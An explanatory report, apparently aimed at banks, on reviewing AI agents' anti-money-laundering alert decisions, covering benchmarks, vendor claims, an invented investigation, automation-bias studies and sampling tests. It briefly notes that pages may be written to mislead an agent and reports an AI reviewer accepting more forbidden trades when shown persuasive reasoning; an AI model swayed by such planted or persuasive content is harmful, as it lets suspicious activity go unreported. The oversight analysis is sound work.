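For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions came from errors of judgement, and the rest came from errors in handling the data. The models often found the warning signs but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer who checks only the facts can therefore miss a wrong decision, because every fact in the file may be right. Eight of the models also missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity. Missed escalations are harder for a bank to notice, because an investigator reviews escalated alerts and can correct mistakes, but usually nobody reviews closed ones.

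The benchmark uses the analysts' decisions as its answer key, but analysts make mistakes. If they were wrong about 10% of the cases, a model that decided every case correctly would score 90%, while one that repeated all their mistakes would score 100%. The key may be wrong for some of the 24 cases that every model failed. Randall's report also doesn't include the number of cases that called for escalation, so the 65% is hard to interpret. If analysts had closed 65% of the alerts, a program that closed every alert would also have scored 65%.

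It also leaves open whether the models could search the web. If they couldn't, the results measure how well the models reasoned about a prepared file, and searching for outside evidence would add further errors.

Bretton also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI-native financial crime operations* page offers investigations by AI agents together with experienced human investigators, and low scores for general-purpose models working alone help to sell that combination. Bretton also advertises that one customer's escalations from first-line analysts to enhanced review fell by about 95%. If a team used to escalate 200 alerts a month and now escalates 10, the bank needs to know what was in the other 190. Fewer escalations could mean better decisions, or the same error that most of the models made in Bretton's own test.

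### What FNBO and Alviere report

Companies that use AI agents report far better results. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has assets of $34.6 billion, uses Nasdaq Verafin's agents for enhanced due diligence and sanctions alerts. Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage* reports a 50% reduction in the time spent on both. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says that gathering information by hand gave investigators different starting points, and that the agents fixed this. An agent does have this advantage over people with different habits if it runs the same searches on every case.

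The 50% measures speed, and the case study doesn't describe a test of accuracy or explain how the bank measured the time. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* does quote Dawson on accuracy, saying that in quality assurance the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review". The quotation comes without the number of cases or an explanation of how the bank decided which ones required review. If the bank's own reviewers decided, the figure can't include cases that both they and the agents missed.

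The figures come from the bank and its vendor, which have close ties. Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Implementation* (2026) notes that FNBO's former Bank Secrecy Act officer now works on product strategy at the vendor. Crosman's news report, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026), also cites the bank as the source for the halved research time. When Nasdaq announced that more than 650 institutions had adopted the agents, it put the time saved on enhanced due diligence at "up to" 50%. FNBO's result is therefore at the top of the advertised range, and other banks may save less.

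Alviere, which provides payment services that other companies offer under their own brands, tested an agent from the software firm Hawk on three months of past alerts from four lines of business. Alviere then compared the agent's decisions with those its analysts had already made. Hawk's *AML Investigative Agent* (2026) reports that the agent escalated 100% of the confirmed true positives and closed 98% of the alerts that analysts had judged to be false positives.

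Hawk doesn't give the number of alerts, which matters most for judging the 100% figure. An agent that misses a quarter of suspicious cases would still catch five out of five about 24% of the time, but it would almost never catch 100 out of 100.

The agent also found 13 risks that people had missed, according to Hawk's *Agentic AI for AML Investigations*. One began with a transfer of only $500, which led to an account that took in cash and passed it on to people in Mexico and to a broker with no clear connection to the customer. Another involved an account that looked harmless until the agent examined the company it was trading with. These findings are useful, but they also show that the analysts' decisions, which the test used as its answer key, contained mistakes. If the analysts wrongly closed other alerts and the agent closed them too, the test counted those mistakes as successes.

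It is also unclear whether analysts made all of the earlier decisions. In February 2026 a rival company, Sphinx (2026), announced that its AI agents were reviewing the alerts that Hawk's software raised at Alviere, and had automatically closed 86.1% of cases. Hawk describes the answer key as analysts' decisions but doesn't give dates for the three months. If the two periods overlap, part of the test may have compared one AI agent with another.

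Hawk's 98% and the benchmark's 65% could both be right. Hawk set up its agent around Alviere's own procedures and told it what was normal in each line of business. Alviere's alerts may also have been easier. Sphinx puts the share of false positives in Alviere's queues at roughly 80%, so a program that closed every alert would have agreed with a perfect analyst about that often. The benchmark also required an adequate record for a pass, while Hawk's published figures cover only the decisions.

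Neither company's results show much about how well agents use open sources. Hawk's account of the Alviere test is mostly about customer information, the flow of funds and links between accounts. An agent could analyse all of these well and still confuse two companies called Dunmere.

### How to review the file

If the software allows it, the investigator should form a provisional view before reading the agent's recommendation. For Tessaly, the investigator would first look at the payments, the customer profile and the owner's reply, and write down what still needs an explanation. The note could be as short as "Why would a car dealer pay a tile importer $124,000? Check that Dunmere is still trading." An investigator who had written this would notice that the agent never checked whether Dunmere was still trading.

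Reaching a conclusion before reading the agent's recommendation is the part of the review most likely to catch an error of judgement, because the analyst can then compare the two. It takes a few minutes per case. Many systems put the recommendation at the top of the screen, but a bank can ask its vendor to hide it until the analyst has entered a view. If this step is too slow for a long queue of simple alerts, the bank could require it only for complex cases and a random selection of the others.

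Next, the investigator opens each cited page and asks two questions. Does the page support the claim, and is it about this customer or company? For four of the claims in the invented file, the answers might look like this:

| Claim in the file | Source the agent cited | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tessaly imports lighting | Shipping database | Correct: two containers of light fittings arrived from Quillon in April |
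| Dunmere is an established car dealer | Newspaper article about a business award | A real article, but about a Dunmere Auto Sales in another state |
| Dunmere bought showroom lights | Tessaly's invoice | The invoice lists "assorted fixtures"; only the owner mentioned a showroom |
| There is no adverse media | The agent's search record | One English search for the company's name, and none for the owner's |

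The article about the business award would pass a quick check, because the link works and the headline contains the right name. The agent made a different mistake with the claim about showroom lights, reporting something the owner had said as fact.

Opening only a few of the cited pages reduces risk less than it seems to. If one of twelve citations is wrong, an investigator who opens three at random will miss it 75% of the time. When there isn't time to open all twelve, it is better to open the ones the recommendation depends on. In Tessaly's case, these are the sources about Dunmere, because the $124,000 would still need an explanation even if all the shipping records were correct.

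The investigator should open the page as well as read the agent's reasons for recommending it. Chernakov and colleagues see written reasons as a way to let reviewers evaluate a score quickly, and a clear reason does help the investigator find the relevant passage. But when the model misreads a page, the reason it writes is often just as fluent. Someone may also have written the page to mislead the agent. The investigator should therefore grade the page as if the agent had never recommended it.

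The investigator then repeats one of the agent's searches in different words, ideally words that could turn up evidence to overturn the recommendation. The agent may have searched for "Dunmere Auto Sales car dealer", which tends to find pages that describe Dunmere as a car dealer. Searching for "Dunmere Auto Sales licence surrendered" or "Dunmere Auto Sales closed" is more likely to find contrary evidence, and checking the licence register directly is better still. For a person, the investigator might search for an earlier surname or for the name in its original alphabet. Using the original alphabet is particularly important when the system reads only English, as the one from Luxembourg does.

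If the new search finds something important, the investigator should add it to the file and also check the agent's other searches on the same point, since the discovery shows that the agent's searching was incomplete.

The hardest part is noticing what is missing. Analysts can find gaps by going back to the possible explanations for the activity and checking whether and how the agent tested each one. In the invented file, all twelve sources are about whether Tessaly sells lighting. The agent didn't look for evidence that would show whether Tessaly was moving money for Dunmere.

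The search record can reveal other gaps if it also lists the pages the agent couldn't open. Court records and company registers often sit behind forms, fees or logins that stop automated tools, so the most reliable sources may be the ones an agent fails to reach. If the record shows that a court website failed to load, the agent reported "no court cases found" without searching that site. A bank that can't get such a record from its vendor has no good way to tell whether the agent searched a source and found nothing or never searched it.

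A wrong detail that doesn't affect the decision, such as a misspelled street name, only needs correcting. But if a claim that supports the recommendation is wrong, the investigator should set the recommendation aside and decide the case again. For Tessaly, removing the article about the other Dunmere leaves no evidence that Dunmere was trading, and the licence register shows that it had given up its licence, so the recommendation changes from closing the case to reporting it.

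This review might take 25 minutes, so if Tessaly's case would have taken two hours by hand, the agent still saves most of that time. Investigators would save more by just reading the summary and clicking "approve". Hawk's *Can Agentic AI Investigate AML Alerts* promises to turn lengthy reviews of false positives into "quick, confident approvals". Whether that is a benefit depends on how the investigator became confident. The case record should therefore list the pages the investigator opened and the search they repeated, so that a later reader can tell whether they checked the agent's work before approving it.

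### Why a second model reading the same pages is not an independent check

A bank could give the agent's file to a second model and ask it to find mistakes, which is cheap and can be worth doing. Bretton AI sells a tool that does this. It reads the narrative, the findings, the transactions and the agent's record of its investigation, then lists specific problems, each with a quotation from the case so that the criticism is easy to verify. It also fills in a quality-control form for a human reviewer.

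But a checker that reads only the case file can't find facts that aren't in it. The second model may flag that the invoice doesn't mention a showroom, and may even suggest checking Dunmere's licence. It can't establish that Dunmere surrendered the licence, because only the register records that. If the file contains a false article and nothing that contradicts it, both models may treat the article as true.

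Suppose an agent gets 10 out of 100 files wrong. In five it misread a source, and in the other five it missed an important source or relied on a false one. A second model that reads the same material catches four of the misreadings and none of the other errors, so six wrong files remain. A checker who does a new search catches four errors of each kind, so two remain. If the bank assumed that the second model was as good as a new search, it would believe that two files were still wrong when there were actually six.

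Different models can also make the same mistakes when they reason. In L1 AML Bench, 14 models passed 28% of attempts on average. If their failures had been unrelated, the chance of all 14 failing a given case would have been about 1%, so we would expect this to happen in less than one of the 79 cases. In fact, all 14 failed 24 cases. Some of those cases were probably very hard, and the answer key may have been wrong in others. Either way, a second model's agreement would have been much weaker evidence for the bank than it seemed.

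In the Luxembourg experiment, three models from three companies gave people on regulators' watchlists average scores of 0.179, 0.169 and 0.167. Their agreement is limited evidence that the scores are right, because the system can save one set of search results and give it to every model. If an important article was missing from the first ten results, it was missing for all three.

A second model is more useful if it starts from the alert instead of the finished file. It should choose its own searches, preferably with a different search engine and direct access to official registers, and reach a conclusion before anyone compares it with the first model's. This costs more, and the two models may still miss the same things because they were trained similarly. The bank could use this check only where a mistake would be serious, and have a person review any case where the models disagree.

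Human reviewers can make the same mistake. An investigator who reads only the agent's file has no more evidence than a second model reading the same file, and a colleague's approval adds none if they also read only the file. For Tessaly, searching the licence register would take a few minutes and could contradict everything the agent wrote about Dunmere.

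## Why reviewers approve wrong conclusions

An investigator can approve the agent's recommendation on Tessaly with one click. Banks rarely look at closed alerts again, so a wrong approval tends to be final.

Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 alerts deserve escalation. An AI system recommends escalating 1,000 alerts, including 400 of those 500, and closing the other 9,000, so 100 of its recommended closures are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of these errors leaves 30 suspicious cases closed, while one who mostly defers to the system and catches 10% leaves 90.

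The bank would struggle to distinguish these two reviewers using its ordinary statistics. If neither overrides a correct closure, the careful reviewer agrees with 99.2% of the recommended closures and the deferential one with 99.9%.

### What leads a reviewer to approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output when one's own evidence or reasoning should have led to another answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises the two errors it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an investigator accepts the award article about the wrong Dunmere. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag, as when an investigator never asks about Dunmere's licence because the agent didn't mention it.

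Attention also fades when errors are rare, and in the example only one recommended closure in 90 is wrong. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss a larger share of targets as those targets become rarer. This can cancel the benefit of better software. If a new version cuts wrong closures from 100 to 50, but reviewers relax and catch 10% of them instead of 70%, 45 remain, compared with 30 before.

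A fluent narrative causes a different problem, called anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Once the investigator has read that Tessaly sold lights to an established car dealer, an invoice for "assorted fixtures" seems to fit. Leigh Coney, a consultant cited in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, argues that experts judge work partly by its structure, plausibility and professional tone, and look no further when these seem right.

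Some AI reviewers may have the same weakness. In *ReguSim* (2026), a test on simulated trading orders, Claude Fable accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the market, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and compliance notes. Three other models showed no clear effect.

Time quotas can lead even an unbiased reviewer to approve wrong conclusions. A bank that expects 90 files in a 7.5-hour day allows five minutes for each. A reviewer who spent 25 minutes on each file, opening the important sources and repeating a search, would finish 18 a day.

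Finally, an override creates work. The reviewer may have to write out the reasons, attach evidence, open a case and defend the decision to a supervisor, whereas approving a wrong closure rarely has consequences for the reviewer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that people can also notice an error without acting on it. Trainee radiologists in the study saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk, and in 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly, they still followed the AI when deciding what to do for the patient. The figure doesn't explain why they did so, but it does mean that asking reviewers to "spot errors" solves only part of the problem.

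### Dismissing alerts by habit

People can also trust a system too little, often because of false alarms. An analyst who has closed fifty false alerts about restaurant cash may close the next one after reading only its title. When 94% of a rule's alerts are false positives, closing the alert is usually the correct decision.

In the example, 600 of the 1,000 alerts that the system recommends escalating are false alarms. If a reviewer tired of false alarms also dismisses a quarter of the 400 suspicious alerts, the bank misses another 100 suspicious cases, as many as the system missed. The same reviewer can trust the system too much when it recommends closing an alert and too little when it recommends escalating one. Both mistakes close alerts that should have been escalated, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

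One remedy is to send analysts fewer false alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Three analysts used the system live for a month. More than 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, up from 61% under the earlier process, while the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts also said the AI's written explanations reduced their effort. But if they read those explanations before judging which alerts were worthwhile, persuasive writing could account for part of the improvement.

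### Experiments with fraud analysts

No published controlled experiment appears to have measured how often money-laundering analysts approve wrong AI conclusions. The three mule analysts gave feedback, and the six investigators who worked with Naik and colleagues rated drafts, but neither group had to find planted errors. The nearest financial evidence comes from fraud analysts.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts accepted or declined online purchases that a fraud model was uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation listing the six factors that most affected the score. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, far more than in real life.

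Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the real fraud rate of 15% (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). They used 500 purchases for each condition and let the analysts escalate difficult ones. The ranges below cover three methods of generating explanations.

| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Fraud caught | Time | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Fraud caught | Time |
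|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 62% | 36% | 60 s | 77% | 49% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 45 s | 82% | 49% | 51 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 38–41% | 58–67 s |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments. It reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss in the first, while in the second their accuracy rose. That rise is less encouraging than it looks, because analysts who saw the score approved 81% of purchases instead of 72%, and approving more purchases is bound to improve accuracy when most are honest. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time without catching any fraud.

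The score also cut escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. Analysts said they were certain of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27 to 36% when they also had an explanation. But the explanations did not reduce the cost of their mistakes. Analysts with explanations caught a smaller share of the fraud, though that could be chance because each condition had only about 75 frauds. Their mistakes cost about the same when the researchers swapped in irrelevant explanations, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

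Both experiments used three people, who went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. The analysts also spent about a minute on each purchase and never read a written investigation. The findings are a good reason not to treat analysts' confidence as evidence that a tool works, but they don't show how often anti-money-laundering teams make mistakes.

### Wrong all-clears

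A larger experiment from computer security more closely resembles the review of an AI agent's files. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. The agent sorts emails that staff have reported as phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. One saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, one worked without the agent, and one unknowingly received the emails in the agent's order.

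Each analyst judged 25 emails, and one group also saw the agent's verdicts. Bono had made two of these verdicts wrong, labelling a harmless email "malicious" and a malicious one "harmless", the latter with a plausible false reason. Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. The false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. Analysts who saw it misjudged the harmless email 54% of the time, compared with 48% for those who didn't.

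A recommendation to close an alert is also an all-clear, and wrong closures were the more common error for most models in L1 AML Bench. If Bono's rates applied to the 100 wrong closures in the example, reviewers would miss 46 with the recommendation on the screen and 17 without it.

But the unaided analysts also flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdicts. Seeing the verdicts seems to have made analysts less suspicious in general, which helped when the agent was right. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the difference between the groups, because analysts who saw verdicts always saw the email that the agent wrongly cleared after the first five emails, whereas the unaided group could see it at any point.

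Radiologists show a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from Britain's breast-screening programme examined 60 mammograms alone, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images. When the tool wrongly flagged healthy cases, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of them instead of 21%.

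The errors came from a real product, which makes the experiment stronger than one with invented advice. But the tool was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases, a much larger share than in a clinic, and every reader used it in the second round. The direction of the effect probably carries over to banks better than its size. Omissions could be more common in a bank, because an analyst may have to find the decisive evidence in a register that isn't mentioned in the file, while a radiologist has it on the screen. But an analyst can search for more evidence, which a radiologist reading a mammogram usually can't do.

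Experience helps reviewers catch wrong conclusions, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a supposed AI system. The least experienced rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust. In a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings had a strong influence on inexperienced readers but not on very experienced ones.

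Not every study finds that people defer to automated systems. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on their usual kind of work, while many of the nine had used online participants with little reason to care. Crime analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) often checked AI suggestions with their traditional methods. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists identified most of the details an AI system had made up.

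Doctors can catch an invented detail more easily than a missing one, because it conflicts with a record they already have. Experts seem to check well when they have a quick, familiar method, and the phishing and mammography results show that expertise alone is not enough.

### What bankers believe

Bank staff also worry about deference. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US bank professionals which of four human factors posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first at 34%, followed by misaligned incentives (27%), a lack of skills (21%) and staff using AI tools without approval (17%).

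The poll measures opinion, so its 34% figure is neither the share of wrong conclusions that reviewers approve nor the share of banks that have the problem. Many respondents work in areas such as credit risk rather than anti-money-laundering. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, concludes that training alone can't fix automation bias and that banks should reward the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

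### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If an all-clear makes people less suspicious, one remedy is to hide it until they have formed their own view. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But an experiment led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane found almost no benefit, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and switched to it in 33.9% when they made their own assessment first.

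This weakens the argument for asking analysts to record a provisional view but doesn't refute it. The radiologists went back to the same image, whereas an analyst who has written "check that Dunmere is still trading" has something new to look up. The Milan study didn't test whether that difference matters. The bank can make the provisional view more likely to help by keeping the first note on file and requiring anyone who changes their mind to name the evidence that changed it. At three minutes a file, the notes for 9,000 closures would take 450 hours.

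### Explanations and confidence scores

Research on AI explanations gives contradictory results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict students' results or people's incomes with help from GPT-4o. People followed the AI's predictions more often when a written explanation was added, but their own answers were no more accurate. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

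Other explanations did help. In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong ratings, to about 17% or 18%. The heatmaps always came in the last session, so practice may have contributed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of law-school admission questions correctly with an AI's explanation and 48.5% when they saw only its answer, while the AI alone scored 60%.

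The most likely reason for the difference is how easily people can check the explanation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task. A reader can test an argument in an admission question using only what is on the page. The statement that Dunmere is "an established car dealer" sounds like an explanation, but the reader can't test it without looking outside the file.

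An explanation should therefore give each claim with the exact passage that supports it. Consistent with this, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with 14 analysts at two securities regulators, some of whom received AI reports on companies suspected of exaggerating their use of AI. Those analysts found 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43.1% faster than the others. They particularly valued having evidence for each claim instead of a verdict on the whole document. Analysts can still make worse decisions when the AI is wrong, even if they do better on average.

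Links to sources are easy to add, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people open them. A quotation beside the claim takes the reader less effort, but it still needs checking.

Confidence scores are even easier to provide, but the evidence that they help is weaker. In the experiment with admission questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities were less likely to follow its answers, whether wrong or right. They scored 47.0%, no better than people who saw only the answer. Reassuring figures may even make reviewers more likely to defer to the system. Bono told analysts that the agent's "harmless" verdicts were 95% correct, which is a good reason to trust most of them but doesn't help identify the wrong ones. A score is useful if low values reliably pick out the files the system got wrong, and the bank has to test that on its own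 cases.

### Planted errors, rotation, quotas and second reviewers

Coney suggests putting deliberate errors into AI output and telling the team how many it caught. This should help reviewers stay vigilant by making errors less rare. If a bank added 180 wrong closures to the 9,000 in the example, reviewers would meet one in about 33 files instead of one in 90. Writing the added files would take time, and reviewing them properly would take another 75 hours. Staff would also have to remove them so that nobody files a report on an invented customer. Bono used planted errors to measure deference, not to reduce it, so that trial doesn't show whether they keep reviewers alert.

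Coney also recommends rotating reviews between teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week and sometimes bringing in outsiders, who haven't grown used to the system. This advice comes from experience rather than a trial. A drawback of rotation is that a newcomer would accept an odd invoice that someone who has reviewed importers for a year will recognise.

Lowering reviewers' quotas is the most direct remedy and the most expensive. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. Reviewing all 9,000 closures takes 750 hours at five minutes each and 3,750 hours at 25 minutes. If the longer review catches 70% of the 100 errors and the shorter one 10%, the bank needs 3,000 more hours to find 60 more suspicious cases, or 50 hours per case. Some banks will find that worthwhile only for their riskiest customers.

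Two reviewers will still miss most errors if each catches few of them. If two people each catch 70% of errors independently, 9 of 100 wrong closures remain. If each catches 10%, 81 remain, and the bank has paid for two reviews. The result will be worse still if the second reviewer sees the first approval and relies on it.

Specific instructions may be a simpler way to improve a review. In *ReguSim*, Claude Fable wrongly accepted 19 of the 128 forbidden orders, but only 2 when it was told exactly what to check, and it still accepted every valid order in the test. That result concerns one AI model, but a bank could easily try a similar checklist with people. For example, reviewers might have to confirm in an official register that each important company was trading on the payment date.

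General training in AI is not enough to stop reviewers from approving wrong conclusions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed invented patients with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

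### When to remove the human review

Bono draws a more radical conclusion from the phishing experiment. Because analysts tend to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts anyway, Bono argues that companies should let the agent close those emails, as Microsoft's product already does, and save analysts' time for the rest.

The same data support keeping the review. Analysts who saw the false all-clear still caught 54% of the malicious emails, all of which would have been missed without a review. At those rates, reviewers would find 54 of the 100 wrong closures in the example. They would also overrule about 1,250 of the 8,900 correct ones, or about 23 needless escalations for each suspicious case they caught. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case can do, which may be far greater for money laundering than for a malicious email.

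The case for removal is stronger when the review has become a formality. A reviewer who spends 750 hours on 9,000 closures and catches 10 errors spends 75 hours per error caught. The same hours would allow 1,800 reviews of 25 minutes. Even a random selection of 1,800 files would contain about 20 of the wrong closures, and a reviewer who caught 70% would find 14. If the bank could select riskier files containing half of the errors, the reviewer would find 35. The software would then close the other 7,200 alerts alone, where the rules on automated decisions allow it.

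Patrick Hall of George Washington University warned in American Banker that companies will always be tempted to take people out of the process because paying for both agents and reviewers costs more. A bank that hasn't measured how many errors its reviewers catch can't tell whether their review is a formality that finds 10 suspicious cases or a check that finds 70.

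## Testing whether the checks work

A bank usually doesn't know which conclusions were wrong, so it can't measure how many of them its reviewers catch. Managers, auditors and examiners who judge the checking therefore have to create most of the evidence by testing.

### The missing answer key

A card company soon learns which payments were fraudulent because cardholders complain. Money laundering has no direct victim, and banks receive little feedback on the suspicious activity reports (SARs) they file, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes. A SAR doesn't confirm laundering either, because SARs often contain unverified suspicions, according to *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project whose team includes staff of Handelsbanken and Swedbank. Banks learn even less from closed alerts, which they rarely look at again.

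Confirmed cases may not be typical. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a simulation of payments, only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and evasive schemes received one about half as often as standard ones. Testing against confirmed labels would therefore underrate a model that is good at catching evasive schemes. These figures come from the design of the simulation, but real banks may well have the same problem.

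Many tests, such as the one in Hawk's *Can Agentic AI Investigate AML Alerts With the Same Rigor*, treat past analyst decisions as the correct answers, which can make a better system look worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 old alerts deserved escalation and analysts escalated 35 of those. A system that copies every analyst decision scores 100%, while one that also escalates 10 of the 15 alerts they missed scores 99%.

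A bank can build a smaller but better answer key by having two experienced investigators work the same alerts separately, with time for a full search, and a third settle any disagreement. The investigators should judge whether the evidence available at the time justified closing the alert, not whether the customer was laundering money. An article published a month after the alert was closed may be a reason to reopen the case, but it doesn't make the original decision wrong.

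### Reviewing closed alerts again

Suppose a bank closed 100,000 alerts last quarter. A tester draws 300 of them at random and hides the original decision, the notes, the analyst's name and any AI recommendation from the reviewers. The tester also mixes in some escalated alerts so that the reviewers don't assume every alert should have been closed. The reviewers investigate each alert and record a decision before they see the original one.

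Analysts should do their own searching, because a case file can reveal a recommendation even when it has been hidden. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one AI agent gathers evidence about Bitcoin transactions and a language model then judges it. They hid the risk scores from the judging model, but the first agent had seen them. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring transaction, both lawful, a statistical test correctly identified which was which about 80% of the time. The number of wallets the agent had looked up and whether it had run out of steps were among the best clues.

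Reviewers should grade the decision and the written reasons separately. A Hong Kong supervisory review found that banks had closed some alerts without sufficient justification, according to Timothy Loh's *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering*, but some of those closures may still have been correct. Reviewers should also look more closely when the same reasons appear in many files. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's guidance, *Transaction Monitoring, Screening and Suspicious Transaction Reporting* (2023), tells banks to be cautious about pre-defined answers.

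The main drawback is the time required. At two hours per file, 300 full investigations take 600 hours. Web pages may also have changed since the first analyst closed the file, so a reviewer who finds something new has to check whether that analyst could have seen it.

### What 300 correct closures prove

Suppose the reviewers find no wrong closures among the 300. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bank can therefore rule out error rates above about 1%, but up to about 1,000 of the 100,000 closures could still be wrong.

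If none of the files contains an error, reviewers can quickly find this limit by dividing 3 by the number of files. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files. If the reviewers find three errors in 300 files, the best estimate is 1%, but the limit rises to about 2.6%, or 2,600 wrong closures.

Many banks set the sample as a percentage of cases. Bretton's *Replace your AML BPO in 60 days* puts the usual figure for outsourced teams at 5 to 15%, though Bretton is advertising its own review of every case. The error rate that a test can rule out depends on the number of cases sampled, not just the percentage. A 5% sample is 100 cases at a bank that closed 2,000 and 5,000 cases at one that closed 100,000. If neither sample contains an error, the test rules out error rates above about 3% at the small bank and 0.06% at the large one. Either bank could still have up to about 60 wrongly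 closed cases.

The calculation also requires a random sample. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, allows examiners to choose files by judgement, but not to generalize from those files to the rest.

Reviewers miss errors too, so the upper limit on the error rate is higher. If they recognise 70% of the wrong closures they see, finding none in 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.4%, or 1,400 closures. If they recognise only 10%, as many as 10,000 could be wrong. Reviewing every case, as Bretton offers to do, removes the uncertainty from sampling but not the reviewers' mistakes.

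### Separate samples for people and software

Suppose software closed 80,000 of the 100,000 alerts and people closed the other 20,000. A random sample of 300 closures would include only about 60 made by people. Even if all 60 were correct, up to about 5% of the human closures could still be wrong, so the bank should draw 300 from each group.

A tired analyst tends to make scattered mistakes, whereas software may repeat one mistake on every similar alert. The bank's sample of automatically closed alerts should therefore cover each type of alert, and the bank should draw a new sample whenever the model changes. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes a bank that automatically closes alerts with low risk scores, checks a sample of them and tracks the percentage that the system closed wrongly.

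Sampling the riskiest closures more heavily finds more errors, but distorts the overall rate unless the tester corrects for it. In this example, the tester reviews 600 files, mostly from a high-risk group:

| Group | Closures | Files reviewed | Errors found | Estimated wrong closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 500 |
| All others | 90,000 | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 450 |
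| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 21 | 950 |

A purely random sample of 600 files would have contained about six errors instead of 21. But because high-risk files were over-represented, the sample's 3.5% error rate can't be applied to all closures. That would suggest 3,500 wrong closures, while applying each group's error rate to its own closures gives 950. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a US government guide, also covers samples in which some items are more likely to be selected than others.

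A single error in the larger group accounts for almost half of the 950. Finding one error in 200 files is compatible with more than 2,000 wrong closures in that group, so a bank that wants a reliable total has to review more of the ordinary files as well.

### Testing just below the alert threshold

Reviewing closed alerts can't reveal activity that never produced an alert. To find some of it, the tester loosens a rule slightly and investigates the additional alerts.

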